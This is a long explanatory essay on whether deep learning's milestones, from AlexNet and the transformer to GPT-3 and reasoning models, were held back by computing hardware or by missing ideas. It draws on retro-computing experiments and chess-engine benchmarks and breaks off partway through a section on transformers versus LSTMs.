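# Were deep learning's advances held back by compute or by ideas? Arguments that they could have come earlier

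## What it means to be limited by compute or by ideas

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks on large amounts of data. Since about 2012 it has produced most of the field's best-known results, from image recognition to chatbots. Over the same years, computers became much faster and researchers learned a great deal about how to build and train networks, so it is hard to tell which of the two limited progress. Some researchers think several landmark systems could have come years earlier, because fast enough machines already existed and only the know-how was missing. Others think researchers could acquire that know-how only once computing became cheap enough.

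In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write coherent paragraphs of English. The blogger dynomight estimates that in 2005 BlueGene/L, a supercomputer at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, could have done the arithmetic for training GPT-2 in about 41 days. Yet nobody trained anything like it for more than a decade.

### Terms and dates

Compute is the arithmetic a computer performs. Its unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. AXRP's podcast episode *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024) explains a FLOP as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. A training job requires a total number of FLOP, and a machine's speed is the number of FLOP it can perform per second. Writers often use "FLOPs" for both, which causes some confusion.

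A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which a training algorithm sets. The network processes some examples, the algorithm measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. The whole process, from random starting values to a finished model, is called a training run. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it.

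Six advances come up again and again in the dispute:

- 2012, AlexNet. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, described an image-recognition network with 60 million parameters. It took five to six days to train on two graphics cards (GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once). A variant won that year's ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.
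- 2017, the transformer. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced a network design that gave up reading text one step at a time. It relies on attention, an operation through which each word draws information directly from other words, near or far. A transformer can therefore process all the positions of a training text at once, which suits GPUs.
- 2019, GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), this was a transformer language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI made it by scaling up an earlier model more than tenfold in both parameters and data.
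- 2020, GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives it about 175 billion parameters and 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute.
- 2022, ChatGPT. OpenAI (2022) started from a model in its GPT-3.5 series and applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several answers to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and further training then pushes the language model towards answers that the second network scores highly.
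- 2024, o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a model that learned, through large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a score), to work through a problem in a chain of thought before answering. Models of this sort now go by the name of reasoning models.

The list mixes different kinds of advance. GPT-3's advance came mostly from its size, and training it took about 14,000 times as much compute as Vaswani and colleagues had reported for their largest transformer three years earlier. RLHF is a training method that developers apply to a model they already have. Hardware could easily have held back one and not the other.

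### From FLOP to days

Training a language model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP. For each token, the network takes about two FLOP per parameter to make its prediction, and the training algorithm takes about four more to work out the corrections. GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives the 3.14 × 10²³ above.

How long a given machine would take follows from a formula that the research organisation Epoch AI sets out, in a rearranged form, in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*:

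training time = FLOP needed / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a machine's peak speed that a real training run achieves. It is always below 100%, because processors sit idle while data arrives from memory or other chips, and some of the work does not divide evenly among them. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30–50%. Teams that make little effort to optimise may get far less, and Epoch AI's older guide cites a subjective guess of 10%.

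In an invented example, a run needs 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and a laboratory's machine has a peak speed of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The run would take 600,000 seconds, or about a week, at full speed, 23 days at 30% utilisation, and 69 days at 10%. The 41-day figure for BlueGene/L allows for little of this slowdown, because it uses the machine's speed on a standard equation-solving test, which was 76% of its peak according to TOP500's *November 2005* (2005), a ranking of supercomputers.

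FLOP counts are uncertain too. Vaswani and colleagues put the training of their largest transformer at 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while Epoch AI, counting operations from the network's design, estimates 7 × 10¹⁸, about a third as much. Epoch AI allows for an error of that size even in the estimates it marks as confident. An argument about dates is therefore weak if it depends on a factor of two or three.

### Executing, finding and funding an advance

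People who say that an advance "could have come earlier" may mean that someone could have carried out the final training run, that someone could have found the idea, or that someone would have paid for the work. Often one of these claims is true and another is false, and much of the disagreement comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

Execution is the easiest to check. The earliest feasible date of an advance is the first date on which someone who knew the full recipe could have carried it out with the hardware, data and money then available. Hardware can fall short in memory as well as speed. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that GPU memory and the training time they would tolerate limited the size of their network, which they had to split across two GPUs because it did not fit on one.

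What is feasible also depends on the budget. *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, by the research group MIT FutureTech, estimates the cost of training a recent frontier model on old machines, assuming that training takes about 10²⁶ FLOP. On ENIAC, the US Army computer of 1946, it would have cost about $9 billion trillion, or 70 million times current world output, and better ideas could not have made that feasible in 1946. On Titan, the fastest supercomputer of 2012, it would have cost $12 billion, which the group calls hypothetically feasible for a nation-state or a very large company. That seems generous, because at the 25% utilisation the group assumes, one Titan would need about 470 years, and training the model within a year would have required nearly 500 of them.

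Finding an idea can also take compute. Discovery compute is all the compute that researchers use on experiments, including failed ones, before they have a recipe. The largest model in the transformer paper trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs, but that covers only one variant, and the paper's note on contributions credits Niki Parmar with having "designed, implemented, tuned and evaluated countless model variants". It is harder to say how much of this compute was necessary. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much researchers used to develop various innovations, but cautions that they might have managed with less, since people short of compute would probably run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

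Small experiments can miss good ideas, though. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorted known improvements to language models by whether their benefit depends on compute, then tested them on a small model. The compute-dependent ones either made no difference or made the model slightly worse, yet they tended to be the ones that matter most in large models. A researcher with a small machine could therefore have tested a good idea properly and rejected it.

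An advance is idea-limited if the hardware, data and money were already available and only the knowledge of what to do was missing. It is compute-limited if faster or better thinking alone would not have brought it much sooner, because the hardware needed to find it or run it was missing or too expensive. An advance whose final run was feasible early can still be compute-limited if the experiments that led to it needed far more computing than that run.

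Even so, credit can't always be divided cleanly between compute and ideas. Researchers measure a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributed most of a 3,360-fold gain in language modelling between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. Switching to transformers from the LSTM (long short-term memory, the step-by-step network that led language modelling before) gave a 352-fold gain, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on gave a 3.7-fold gain. These numbers are extrapolations, and both gains grow with the size of the training run. If someone had invented the transformer on a much smaller computer, it would have helped much less, and it isn't obvious whether to count the missing benefit as a shortage of ideas or of compute.

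Funding depends on what people can foresee. Dynomight compares language models with the moon landing. In 1961 the American government understood the physics and knew that success would be spectacular, so it could commit money to a distant goal. Around 2000 nobody really knew how to improve language models, what a good one would cost, how long it would take or how good it would be. BlueGene/L cost $290 million, and its owner needed it for nuclear weapons work. The definition of the earliest feasible date deliberately excludes this difficulty, requiring that some organisation of the time could have afforded the run, whether or not any would have wanted to.

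### Data and money as limits

Besides compute and ideas, data and money are possible limits. MIT FutureTech uses nearly the same list, but refers to hardware efficiency instead of compute.

AlexNet's training data were new. Krizhevsky and colleagues noted that it had only recently become possible to collect labelled datasets with millions of images. They trained AlexNet on 1.2 million images from ImageNet, which depended on photographs from the web and on paid workers who labelled them through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had voted up. Reddit, a discussion site, opened only in 2005. Another collection of text might have done as well, but someone would have had to assemble it.

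MIT FutureTech regards data as a consequence of cheap hardware, since a web full of text requires many people to own computers. That history is plausible, but data and compute are still separate limits, because a laboratory with a very fast machine in 2005 would have had only the web of 2005 to draw on.

### Changing what researchers knew

A counterfactual test separates these limits. It holds the history of hardware fixed, changes only what researchers knew or how fast they thought, and estimates how much the date of the advance would change. Fixing the hardware matters because much of the argument on the compute side addresses a different question. MIT FutureTech, for example, argues that earlier researchers might have found the remaining ideas sooner with more computing power and data. This may well be right, but it does not show how much better thinking could have achieved with the machines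 that existed.

How much sooner an advance could have come also depends on how much researchers are imagined to know. If they receive the full recipe, the advance moves to its earliest feasible date, or a little later if funders need persuading. Dynomight imagines a case where they know much less. Civilisation collapses, and its descendants work their way back to the technology of 2005 remembering only one fact about language models, that 10²¹ FLOP is enough to train a useful one on text. They would still have to invent the transformer or something like it, but they would know that the effort was worthwhile. Dynomight thinks they would build such a model sooner than we did, but calls the point debatable. If that is right, part of the delay before GPT-2 came from researchers not knowing that a useful model was possible.

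Researchers who think ten times as fast but get no hints still have to choose among many directions and wait for their experiments to run on the computers of the day. They could hardly do better than people who had the recipe from the start. Suppose an advance arrived in 2017 and its earliest feasible date was 2010. Faster thinking could then have saved at most seven years. It might have saved one year or five, depending on how much discovery compute the search needed.

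Forecasts of AI systems that do AI research depend on this last version of the test, because such systems would add a lot of thinking without adding many chips at first. The extra thinking could speed up the field enormously if ideas were the main limit on past advances, but much less if the main limit was hardware, including the hardware for experiments.

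## A 1989 handwriting network, AlexNet, and the years between

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits from zip codes. It was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image to find the same local pattern anywhere. It learned by backpropagation, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error and so how to adjust that parameter. AlexNet, 23 years later, was also a convolutional network trained by backpropagation, but machines, training methods and datasets had all changed by then. A few experiments help separate the effects of these changes.

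### Modern methods on a network of 1989

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's network and described the result in a blog post, *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*. The exercise is small enough that Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) uses it as coursework.

The original network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a SUN-4/260 workstation. Karpathy's copy trained in about 90 seconds on a MacBook Air's processor, roughly 3,000 times faster. He believed the original images were lost, so he shrank digits from MNIST, a larger collection that later became the standard test. He also guessed some details that the 1989 paper left out. His copy misread 4.09% of the test digits, against 5.00% for the original, which is close enough for the copy to serve as a starting point.

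He then kept the size of the network and the training set fixed and applied later methods. Each row of the table adds one change to those in the rows above it.

| Change | Passes through the training images | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 4.09% |
| Cross-entropy loss, a way of scoring errors that suits sorting into categories | 23 | 4.38% |
| AdamW, a training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each parameter | 23 | 3.59% |
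| Shifting the training images by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19% |
| Dropout and rectified linear units (ReLUs) | 80 | 1.59% |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, so the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. A ReLU is a neuron that outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged. Karpathy found that ReLUs alone gave no substantial gain and credited dropout with most of the improvement in the last step.

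Mistakes fell by about 60%, from 82 to 32 out of 2,007. Chance could explain much of the small changes in the first two steps. Most of the gain came from the shifted images and dropout. Both reduce overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones.

The 1989 workstation could have run all of these methods, so the 60% improvement was held back by a lack of ideas, not compute. The extra passes would have lengthened training from three days to almost twelve, but the finished network would have recognized digits as quickly as before.

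Using 50,000 training images instead of 7,291 also reduced the error, to 2.74% with the old methods and 1.25% with the new ones. Karpathy mentions the cost of labelling the extra images, but training on them would also have taken longer. His run with the old methods went through the larger set 100 times, about 30 times as much training as in 1989, which would have taken the SUN three months.

The experiment isolates the value of later ideas by keeping the model at its 1989 size, which probably makes those ideas look weaker than they are. Karpathy points out that residual connections (shortcuts that carry signals past a layer) and normalisation layers (which keep signals within a steady range) matter only in much larger networks. A miniature transformer for images, with about as many parameters as the 1989 network, did worse than the convolutional design. The experiment is also biased in the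 other direction. Karpathy reports only training and test errors, so he seems to have chosen his changes while watching the test score, and he knew beforehand which methods were likely to work. A failed attempt took him minutes but would have taken LeCun's group days.

After these gains Karpathy ran out of easy improvements and concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer. Training AlexNet took about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, counting 1.43 billion to process an image, three times that with the corrections to the network's weights included, and 90 passes through 1.2 million images. The same method gives about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for the 1989 network. At the speed of LeCun's workstation, training AlexNet would have taken around 60,000 years.

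### An old method on new hardware

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, came close to testing what more compute alone could do for an old method. They trained a multilayer perceptron, a plain network in which every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer, using backpropagation much as people had in the 1980s. But they made the network larger and trained it on a GTX 280, a graphics card made for video games, which was about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor.

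Their best network had 12.1 million parameters and trained for 114.5 hours. It misclassified 35 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, an error rate of 0.35%, compared with 0.39% and 0.40% for the best earlier results. Without the graphics card, the same run would have taken about six months. They concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

The result does not fully support that conclusion. The 0.40% came from a 2003 convolutional network, a better design that made only five more errors on the 10,000 test digits than the 2010 network. A gap that small could easily be luck. The 2010 network also borrowed an idea from the 2003 work. Before each pass, the program rotated, stretched and warped all 60,000 training digits, so the network rarely saw the same image twice. Cireşan and colleagues credit this with keeping so large a network from overfitting.

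The paper is better evidence of how faster hardware helps researchers test their beliefs. In 2010, many believed that plain networks with many layers did not train well, and Cireşan and colleagues asked whether these networks just needed more training. Each test could take weeks or months on an ordinary processor. A fast graphics card let them settle the question much sooner, and the belief turned out to be wrong.

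### The ingredients of AlexNet

Convolutional networks and backpropagation were both more than twenty years old when Krizhevsky and colleagues built AlexNet. Of the newer ideas, they ranked ReLUs, a function that any computer of the 1980s could have calculated, as the most important. A four-layer test network with ReLUs reached a set level of training error six times faster than one with the older S-shaped response. If AlexNet had slowed down by the same factor, its training run of five to six days would have taken about a month.

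Dropout was also new. It roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted substantially. Two other ideas had less effect. Local response normalisation, which makes neighbouring neurons compete, cut the top-5 error (the share of images for which the right label was not among the network's five best guesses) by 1.2 percentage points. Summarising overlapping patches of the network's signals cut it by another 0.3. On the test images of the 2010 ImageNet contest, AlexNet had a top-5 error of 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best earlier published method, so these two ideas explain only a little of its lead.

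AlexNet's hardware was two GTX 580 graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. A version on a single card, with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers, did only 1.2 points worse, though it had about as many parameters in total. The winning entry in 2012 averaged the predictions of seven networks, but it would have won with less computing, since one network alone had an error rate of 18.2%, far ahead of the runner-up. AlexNet was also nowhere near the limit of what its hardware allowed. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, calculate that enough GTX 580s could have trained a vastly larger model.

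ImageNet would have been harder to replace, and Krizhevsky and colleagues later called it the "essential missing ingredient". Earlier collections of labelled images mostly held tens of thousands of pictures, and even ImageNet's 1.2 million were too few for a network of AlexNet's size. The team enlarged the set by a factor of 2,048 with shifted and mirrored copies, and wrote that they would otherwise have had to use a much smaller network.

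ImageNet also made the result much harder for computer vision specialists to dismiss, because it was a large set of real photographs. Cireşan's record on MNIST had not persuaded them, since they regarded MNIST as a toy, as one former sceptic recalled in Communications of the ACM.

None of these experiments removes ImageNet, the graphics cards and the new methods one at a time from the same system, so no one can say how much of the credit each deserves. The ReLU result shows that ideas and compute would be hard to separate anyway. An idea that makes training six times faster saves as much time as a computer that is six times faster, so a researcher who lacks one may be able to make up for it with the other.

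### When graphics cards became usable

Graphics cards were on sale long before AlexNet. Several groups tried them early, but the first results were modest.

In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), Steinkraus, Buck and Simard trained a two-layer network on graphics cards that cost $200 to $500. The cards could only draw pictures, so the researchers had to express the network's arithmetic as the colouring of pixels inside triangles. Their best usable card trained a network of 1,000 hidden neurons 3.3 times faster than their basic program on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. Intel's tuned mathematics library was 2.2 times faster than the basic program on the same Pentium, so the card was only about 1.5 times faster than well-written ordinary code. Another card was faster but rounded numbers too coarsely, and networks trained on it made about twice as many errors.

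Training AlexNet on one card would have taken roughly ten years at the rate Steinkraus and colleagues achieved. This rough estimate may be too pessimistic, because they updated their network after every image and convolutional networks use such chips more efficiently. But it would have to be too high by a factor of more than a hundred for two of these cards to match AlexNet's training time.

The software improved over the next few years. In 2006 *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* showed how to compute a convolutional layer by multiplying large matrices, for which programmers already had fast routines. In 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, a programming language much like C that let people write general programs for its graphics cards without having to express them as graphics operations.

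By 2009, graphics processors had greatly sped up training. In *Large-Scale Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Graphics Processors*, Raina and colleagues (2009) cut the time to train a network with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day. In *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, Scherer and Behnke (2009) trained convolutional networks about 100 times faster and argued that this made it feasible to apply them to high-resolution photographs, which ordinary processors were too slow to handle.

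In April 2009 Alex Krizhevsky, later the first author of the AlexNet paper, wrote up a small project of his own, *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*. He reported that his convolution code ran 125 to 150 times faster on a graphics card than on a desktop processor. Some of these ratios may overstate the cards' advantage, because they depend on how well the researchers wrote the processor code. Even at a third of the reported speedup, a training run of several months would have shrunk to a week or so.

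### How many years could someone have saved?

Suppose a researcher in 2009 had received the full recipe for AlexNet. Cireşan's group measured about 5 billion parameter updates per second on the GTX 280, which had been on sale since 2008, and *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reports 7.5 billion on newer cards. If that ratio is any guide, AlexNet would have taken a week or two to train on a few GTX 280s. They had less memory, so the researcher would have had to split the network across more cards or shrink it somewhat. The training images existed too, since ImageNet already held 8.9 million in autumn 2009.

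That puts the earliest feasible date at about 2009, three years before AlexNet. Krizhevsky's project suggests that he already had most of the equipment he needed by then. His program of April 2009 trained a convolutional network in 20 minutes, but the network had only one convolutional layer and used the older S-shaped activation functions. It classified 58% of a set of small pictures correctly, while his best result with other methods was about 65%. To reach AlexNet, he needed a deeper network, ReLUs, dropout and far more images. Newer graphics cards made the work easier, but he could have done it without them.

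Whether a result like AlexNet's could have come before 2009 depends mostly on whether someone would have built a dataset like ImageNet sooner. The Amazon marketplace that supplied ImageNet's labellers opened only in 2005. Fei-Fei Li was working on ImageNet by 2007, and a mentor told her that year that she had "taken this idea way too far", according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Many colleagues doubted that the algorithms of the day would benefit from so many pictures. Someone who knew the extra pictures would help could have started a year or two before Li did. The lack of such a dataset was therefore partly due to a lack of ideas too, but even a well-informed team would have needed time and money to label a million photographs, and could hardly have done it in the 1990s.

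If such a dataset had existed by 2007 or 2008, a university group could have trained a network on it using the first graphics cards that ran CUDA. A large company might not have needed graphics cards. Cireşan's group estimated in 2011 that a card was more than 50 times as fast as a standard processor. At that ratio, training AlexNet would have taken about 550 processor-days, or several times that on the processors of 2006. A hundred machines sharing the work would have taken weeks. Dividing the work was difficult because the machines have to keep exchanging results over a slow network. Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, solved this problem and trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines in three days, but they had Google's computers and engineers.

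Knowing the full recipe would probably have saved about three years with the dataset that existed, and perhaps four or five if the person who knew it had also built the dataset and had a rich employer. Any earlier, hardware and data would both have been serious obstacles, and in 1989 they were insurmountable.

Researchers who thought faster but didn't have the recipe would have saved less time, and they would have found some of the new methods more easily than others. Dropout helped even Karpathy's network of 9,760 parameters, so in principle someone could have found it on a workstation around 1990. ReLUs would have been easier to miss because they made little difference to that network's error rate. A researcher who tried them in 1989 might well have gone back to the old activation function.

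## Small transformers and chess programs on old computers

Karpathy tried modern methods on a 1989 neural network, but he ran them on a laptop. Several hobbyists have since run modern programs on old computers, and some think people could have built transformers decades before 2017.

### Training on a PDP-11

In *ATTN/11*, the programmer dbrll describes a transformer with 1,216 parameters that learned to reverse a row of eight digits, so that 4 7 4 9 6 3 6 5 becomes 5 6 3 6 9 4 7 4. It was trained on a PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer, with 32 kilobytes of memory. It was given random rows with the right answers and had to learn which input position to use for each output digit. Its accuracy was 100% after 350 training steps, which took five and a half minutes. There are 100 million possible rows, and the program seems to have trained on only one per step, so it must have learned the rule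 rather than memorized the answers.

The first version, written in Fortran, would have needed about six and a half hours on the same machine, for 1,500 steps of about 15 seconds each. Setting separate learning rates (the size of each correction) by hand for three parts of the network greatly reduced the number of steps. Rewriting the program in assembly language, with whole-number arithmetic and a stored table of exponentials, cut each step to about one second. Together, these two kinds of know-how made training some 70 times faster.

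A programmer in the 1970s could have made the same savings, but more slowly. The project's author checked the arithmetic on a modern computer, did most of the tuning on a PDP-11 emulator, and had help from AI tools. In the 1970s, each trial of the slow version would have taken hours on a machine that many people shared.

The whole training run took about 20 million multiplications and additions, estimated at six per parameter per token. At the speed the PDP-11 achieved, training the largest transformer of 2017 would have taken between 4 million and 12 million years.

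In *MacMind*, another hobbyist, SeanFDZ, trained a transformer of the same size on a Macintosh SE/30, a 1989 computer. The model learned a different fixed reordering of eight digits in about 1,000 steps, which took all night. The Macintosh was about a decade newer than the other machine but far slower at this job because the program was written in HyperTalk, a scripting language that the computer interprets line by line.

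### Running a model is much cheaper than training it

Most projects of this kind only run a finished model. In the best-known one, *Running Llama on Windows 98*, the company EXO Labs bought an old Pentium II PC with 128 megabytes of memory for £118.88 and used it to generate text with small language models that use Meta's Llama design. The PC ran at 350 MHz, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI language model runs on a Windows 98 system with Pentium II*, and EXO Labs showed it working in December 2024. EXO Labs copied the trained model files from a MacBook over a network cable.

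The speeds EXO Labs reported can be used to estimate how long training would have taken on the same PC. Training takes about three times as many FLOP per token as running the model, so the PC would process training text at about a third of the speed. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Tokens per second when running | Estimated training time on the same PC |
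|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 39.31 | 5 days |
| 15 million | 1.03 | 28 years |
| 1 billion | 0.0093 | 200,000 years |

EXO Labs estimated the last speed from a fragment of the billion-parameter model and the speed of the disk, because the whole model did not fit in memory.

A model ten times larger runs about ten times slower, but it takes about a hundred times longer to train, because it also needs ten times as much text. Showing that a model can run on an old computer is therefore little evidence that it could have been trained on one. The smallest of the three models could have been trained on the Pentium, and a hundred such PCs could have trained the middle one in a little over three months if they had shared the work perfectly. These times may be several times too long, because a training program can process many tokens each time it fetches a parameter from memory, while a program that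 writes text handles them one by one. Even with that saving, training the largest model would not have been feasible.

The same gap appears on much weaker and much stronger machines. A model for the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, has about 25,000 parameters and takes about a minute to produce each token, according to FeedBagel's *Transformer AI Model Successfully Runs on Commodore 64 with 25,000 Parameters*. The model's maker trained it on another computer with PyTorch, a modern software library.

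The Cray X-MP, a supercomputer of the early 1980s, is at the other extreme. On Hacker News, someone replying to a commenter called rahen proposed that an X-MP with four processors could have run a model with 7 billion parameters, producing a token every couple of seconds. The person put the machine's speed at about 800 million FLOP per second. At that speed, the arithmetic alone would take about 17 seconds per token, which is slow but still usable for some purposes. Training such a model on 20 tokens per parameter would have taken about 230,000 years. The reply did include the qualification "run (not train!)", which people often omit when they cite these demonstrations.

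### Were people held back by ideas?

In the comment that drew this reply, rahen had made the more modest claim that an X-MP could have run a language model of 200,000 to 300,000 parameters, which would have completed code, checked grammar and answered questions about documentation. "Ideas and concepts were the limiting factor, not the hardware," rahen concluded, but also mentioned that large, curated datasets did not exist yet.

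Another commenter, adwn, replied that this was wrong by a factor of about 1,000 for even the most basic understanding of text, and by 10,000 for completing code. adwn argued that speed doesn't help if the output is useless, and quoted a sentence from EXO Labs' smallest model: "I lost my broken broke in my cold rock."

That sample is good evidence that a model of 260,000 parameters would not have been useful, at least with that design and training. The thresholds for larger models are only assertions. In the same exchange, rahen fell back on the claim that a model with a few million parameters might have summarised technical documents on a late-1980s Cray. The hardware could have trained one. Training 5 million parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or six weeks on the four-processor X-MP if it sustained the speed given above. Someone would have had to collect the text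 in machine-readable form and persuade a supercomputer's owner to let them use the machine for six weeks. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether the result would have been worth it, and neither offered a measurement.

Training a model takes a few times the memory of running it, because the computer must also store the corrections to the parameters and some intermediate results. The PDP-11 program keeps three versions of its parameters, which take up 9.6 of its 32 kilobytes. A participant in adwn's thread, arguing for the hardware side, mistakenly concluded that even the tiny Pentium model would have needed about 100 gigabytes to train. The participant had compared the memory needed to run a modern Llama model with the memory of all the machines that might train it in a year, but developers use that many machines mainly to finish sooner.

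The PDP-11 project shows that a 1970s machine could carry out every step of training a transformer, including attention and backpropagation, and that training was practical for small examples. The method itself therefore does not require modern chips.

It gives much less reason to think that a transformer would have been useful. A few lines of ordinary code can reverse a row of digits perfectly without any training. Digit reversal also suits attention unusually well, since the network only has to learn which position to copy from. Language is a harder test, and older methods may do better on it at this size. In adunk's Hacker News thread *Soul Player C64*, one commenter expected a simple n-gram model, which counts how often each word follows the few before it, to predict text better than the Commodore 64's transformer. This was a guess from experience, but it fits the earlier finding that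 the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run.

A transformer might therefore have looked unpromising in 1975, even to its inventor. One comment collected in Summarizer's *Transformer Architecture Origins* argues this and adds that without fast parallel hardware, nobody would have had a reason to design one. A commenter in hammer32's *Show HN* thread on the Macintosh project illustrated the hindsight problem by saying that the digits of pi contain a beautiful Mona Lisa for anyone who knows its position.

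### Chess programs at the speed of old PCs

Chess allows a better measurement because programs have played it for decades and Elo ratings put old and new programs on one scale. The gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results. A well-known point of comparison is 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

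*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, continued a series of experiments that began in 2019 and had its first results in 2020. It tested a modern program, Stockfish 8 (released in 2016), at old speeds. The first experiment did not need an old computer, because a chess program chooses its move by examining a great many possible positions, and limiting that number has much the same effect as using a slower processor. Slowed-down copies of Stockfish played 10,000 games against one another and against older programs, which gave a rating for each speed. Published benchmarks then linked the speeds to the processors of past years.

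At the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486, a 1994 desktop processor, Stockfish played at about Kasparov's level of 2850 points. With the right program, an ordinary PC could have matched the world champion three years before a supercomputer did. By hippke's estimate, the new program was worth at most a little over ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. This is a hardware overhang, meaning that existing hardware could run a much stronger system than anyone has built. The gap was smaller at the speeds of 1980s PCs, because no program can do much on a very slow machine.

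In the test, Stockfish had a gigabyte of memory, which almost no PC had in 1994. That probably matters little, because later checks found that the amount of memory changed the rating by only a few points. The dates could still be off by up to two years, since they depend on when each processor came out.

A more serious objection concerns how Stockfish became so good. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021) raised it in general terms in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, which offered prizes for experiments of this sort. He wanted to exclude knowledge that programmers had gained by playing huge numbers of games on large computers, if a team of the older period could not have done the same. Counting it would exaggerate what human research achieved.

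Stockfish depends heavily on such knowledge. Its developers accept or reject each change after tens of thousands of test games, and by June 2026 the tests had used more than 20,200 years of processor time, according to Wikipedia's article *Stockfish (chess)*. Much of that came after Stockfish 8, but suppose a twentieth of it, about 1,000 years, went into that version. A modern processor core examines roughly 240 times as many positions per second as a 75 MHz Pentium of 1995, so the same tests would have taken about 240,000 years on the older chip. Developers in 1994 could have found the largest improvements with fewer and shorter games, but they could not have found all of Stockfish 8 that way. A desktop champion was therefore feasible by 1994 at the latest for someone who already had the program, but that date does not show when anyone could have written it.

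Christiano also asked for the opposite test, an old program on a new machine, so hippke played Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, against Stockfish 13 on equal modern hardware. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, which put it about 941 rating points behind. It was rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium and about 2689 on the modern hardware. Faster hardware therefore accounted for 274 of the 1,215 points between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish 13 on a modern machine, or 23% of the progress, and better software accounted for the other 77%.

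These percentages depend on the period and the program. Each doubling of compute adds fewer points than the one before, so hardware's share of the improvement shrinks as the period gets longer. That share was about half over the eight years between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13. Rebel gained 274 points from a quarter-century of faster hardware, whereas Stockfish 8 lost about 400 when slowed to the speed of a 1997 PC. Newer programs seem to make better use of fast machines, and Christiano counts this adaptation separately from improvements that would have helped on any machine.

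Other methods attribute more of the improvement to hardware. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) found that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement in chess, Go and three other fields. Hardware and software improved together over the period, and some of the gain needed both, so any single percentage depends on how one assigns the shared gain.

Stockfish 8 is also well suited to old hardware because it does not use a neural network. Leela Chess Zero, which does, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 points on a 200 MHz Pentium. That comparison covers only playing, not training. Programs like Leela learn by playing enormous numbers of games against themselves, and a commenter on Christiano's post thought it implausible to train such large networks on ordinary processors even today, let alone on those from twenty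 years earlier.

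## Could the transformer have come before 2017?

At least one supercomputer could have trained a transformer by 2005, and an ordinary laboratory had the hardware to do so by 2015. It's less clear whether anyone could have invented the transformer before 2017, or would have seen its value after trying it on a small machine. That depends on how the design uses hardware and on how its advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run.

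### Reading a whole sentence at once

An LSTM reads a sentence from left to right, combining each new word with a running summary of everything before it. It can't start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth, so much of a graphics card's capacity sits idle. Processing many sentences in parallel uses some of that capacity, but Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that memory limits how many fit.

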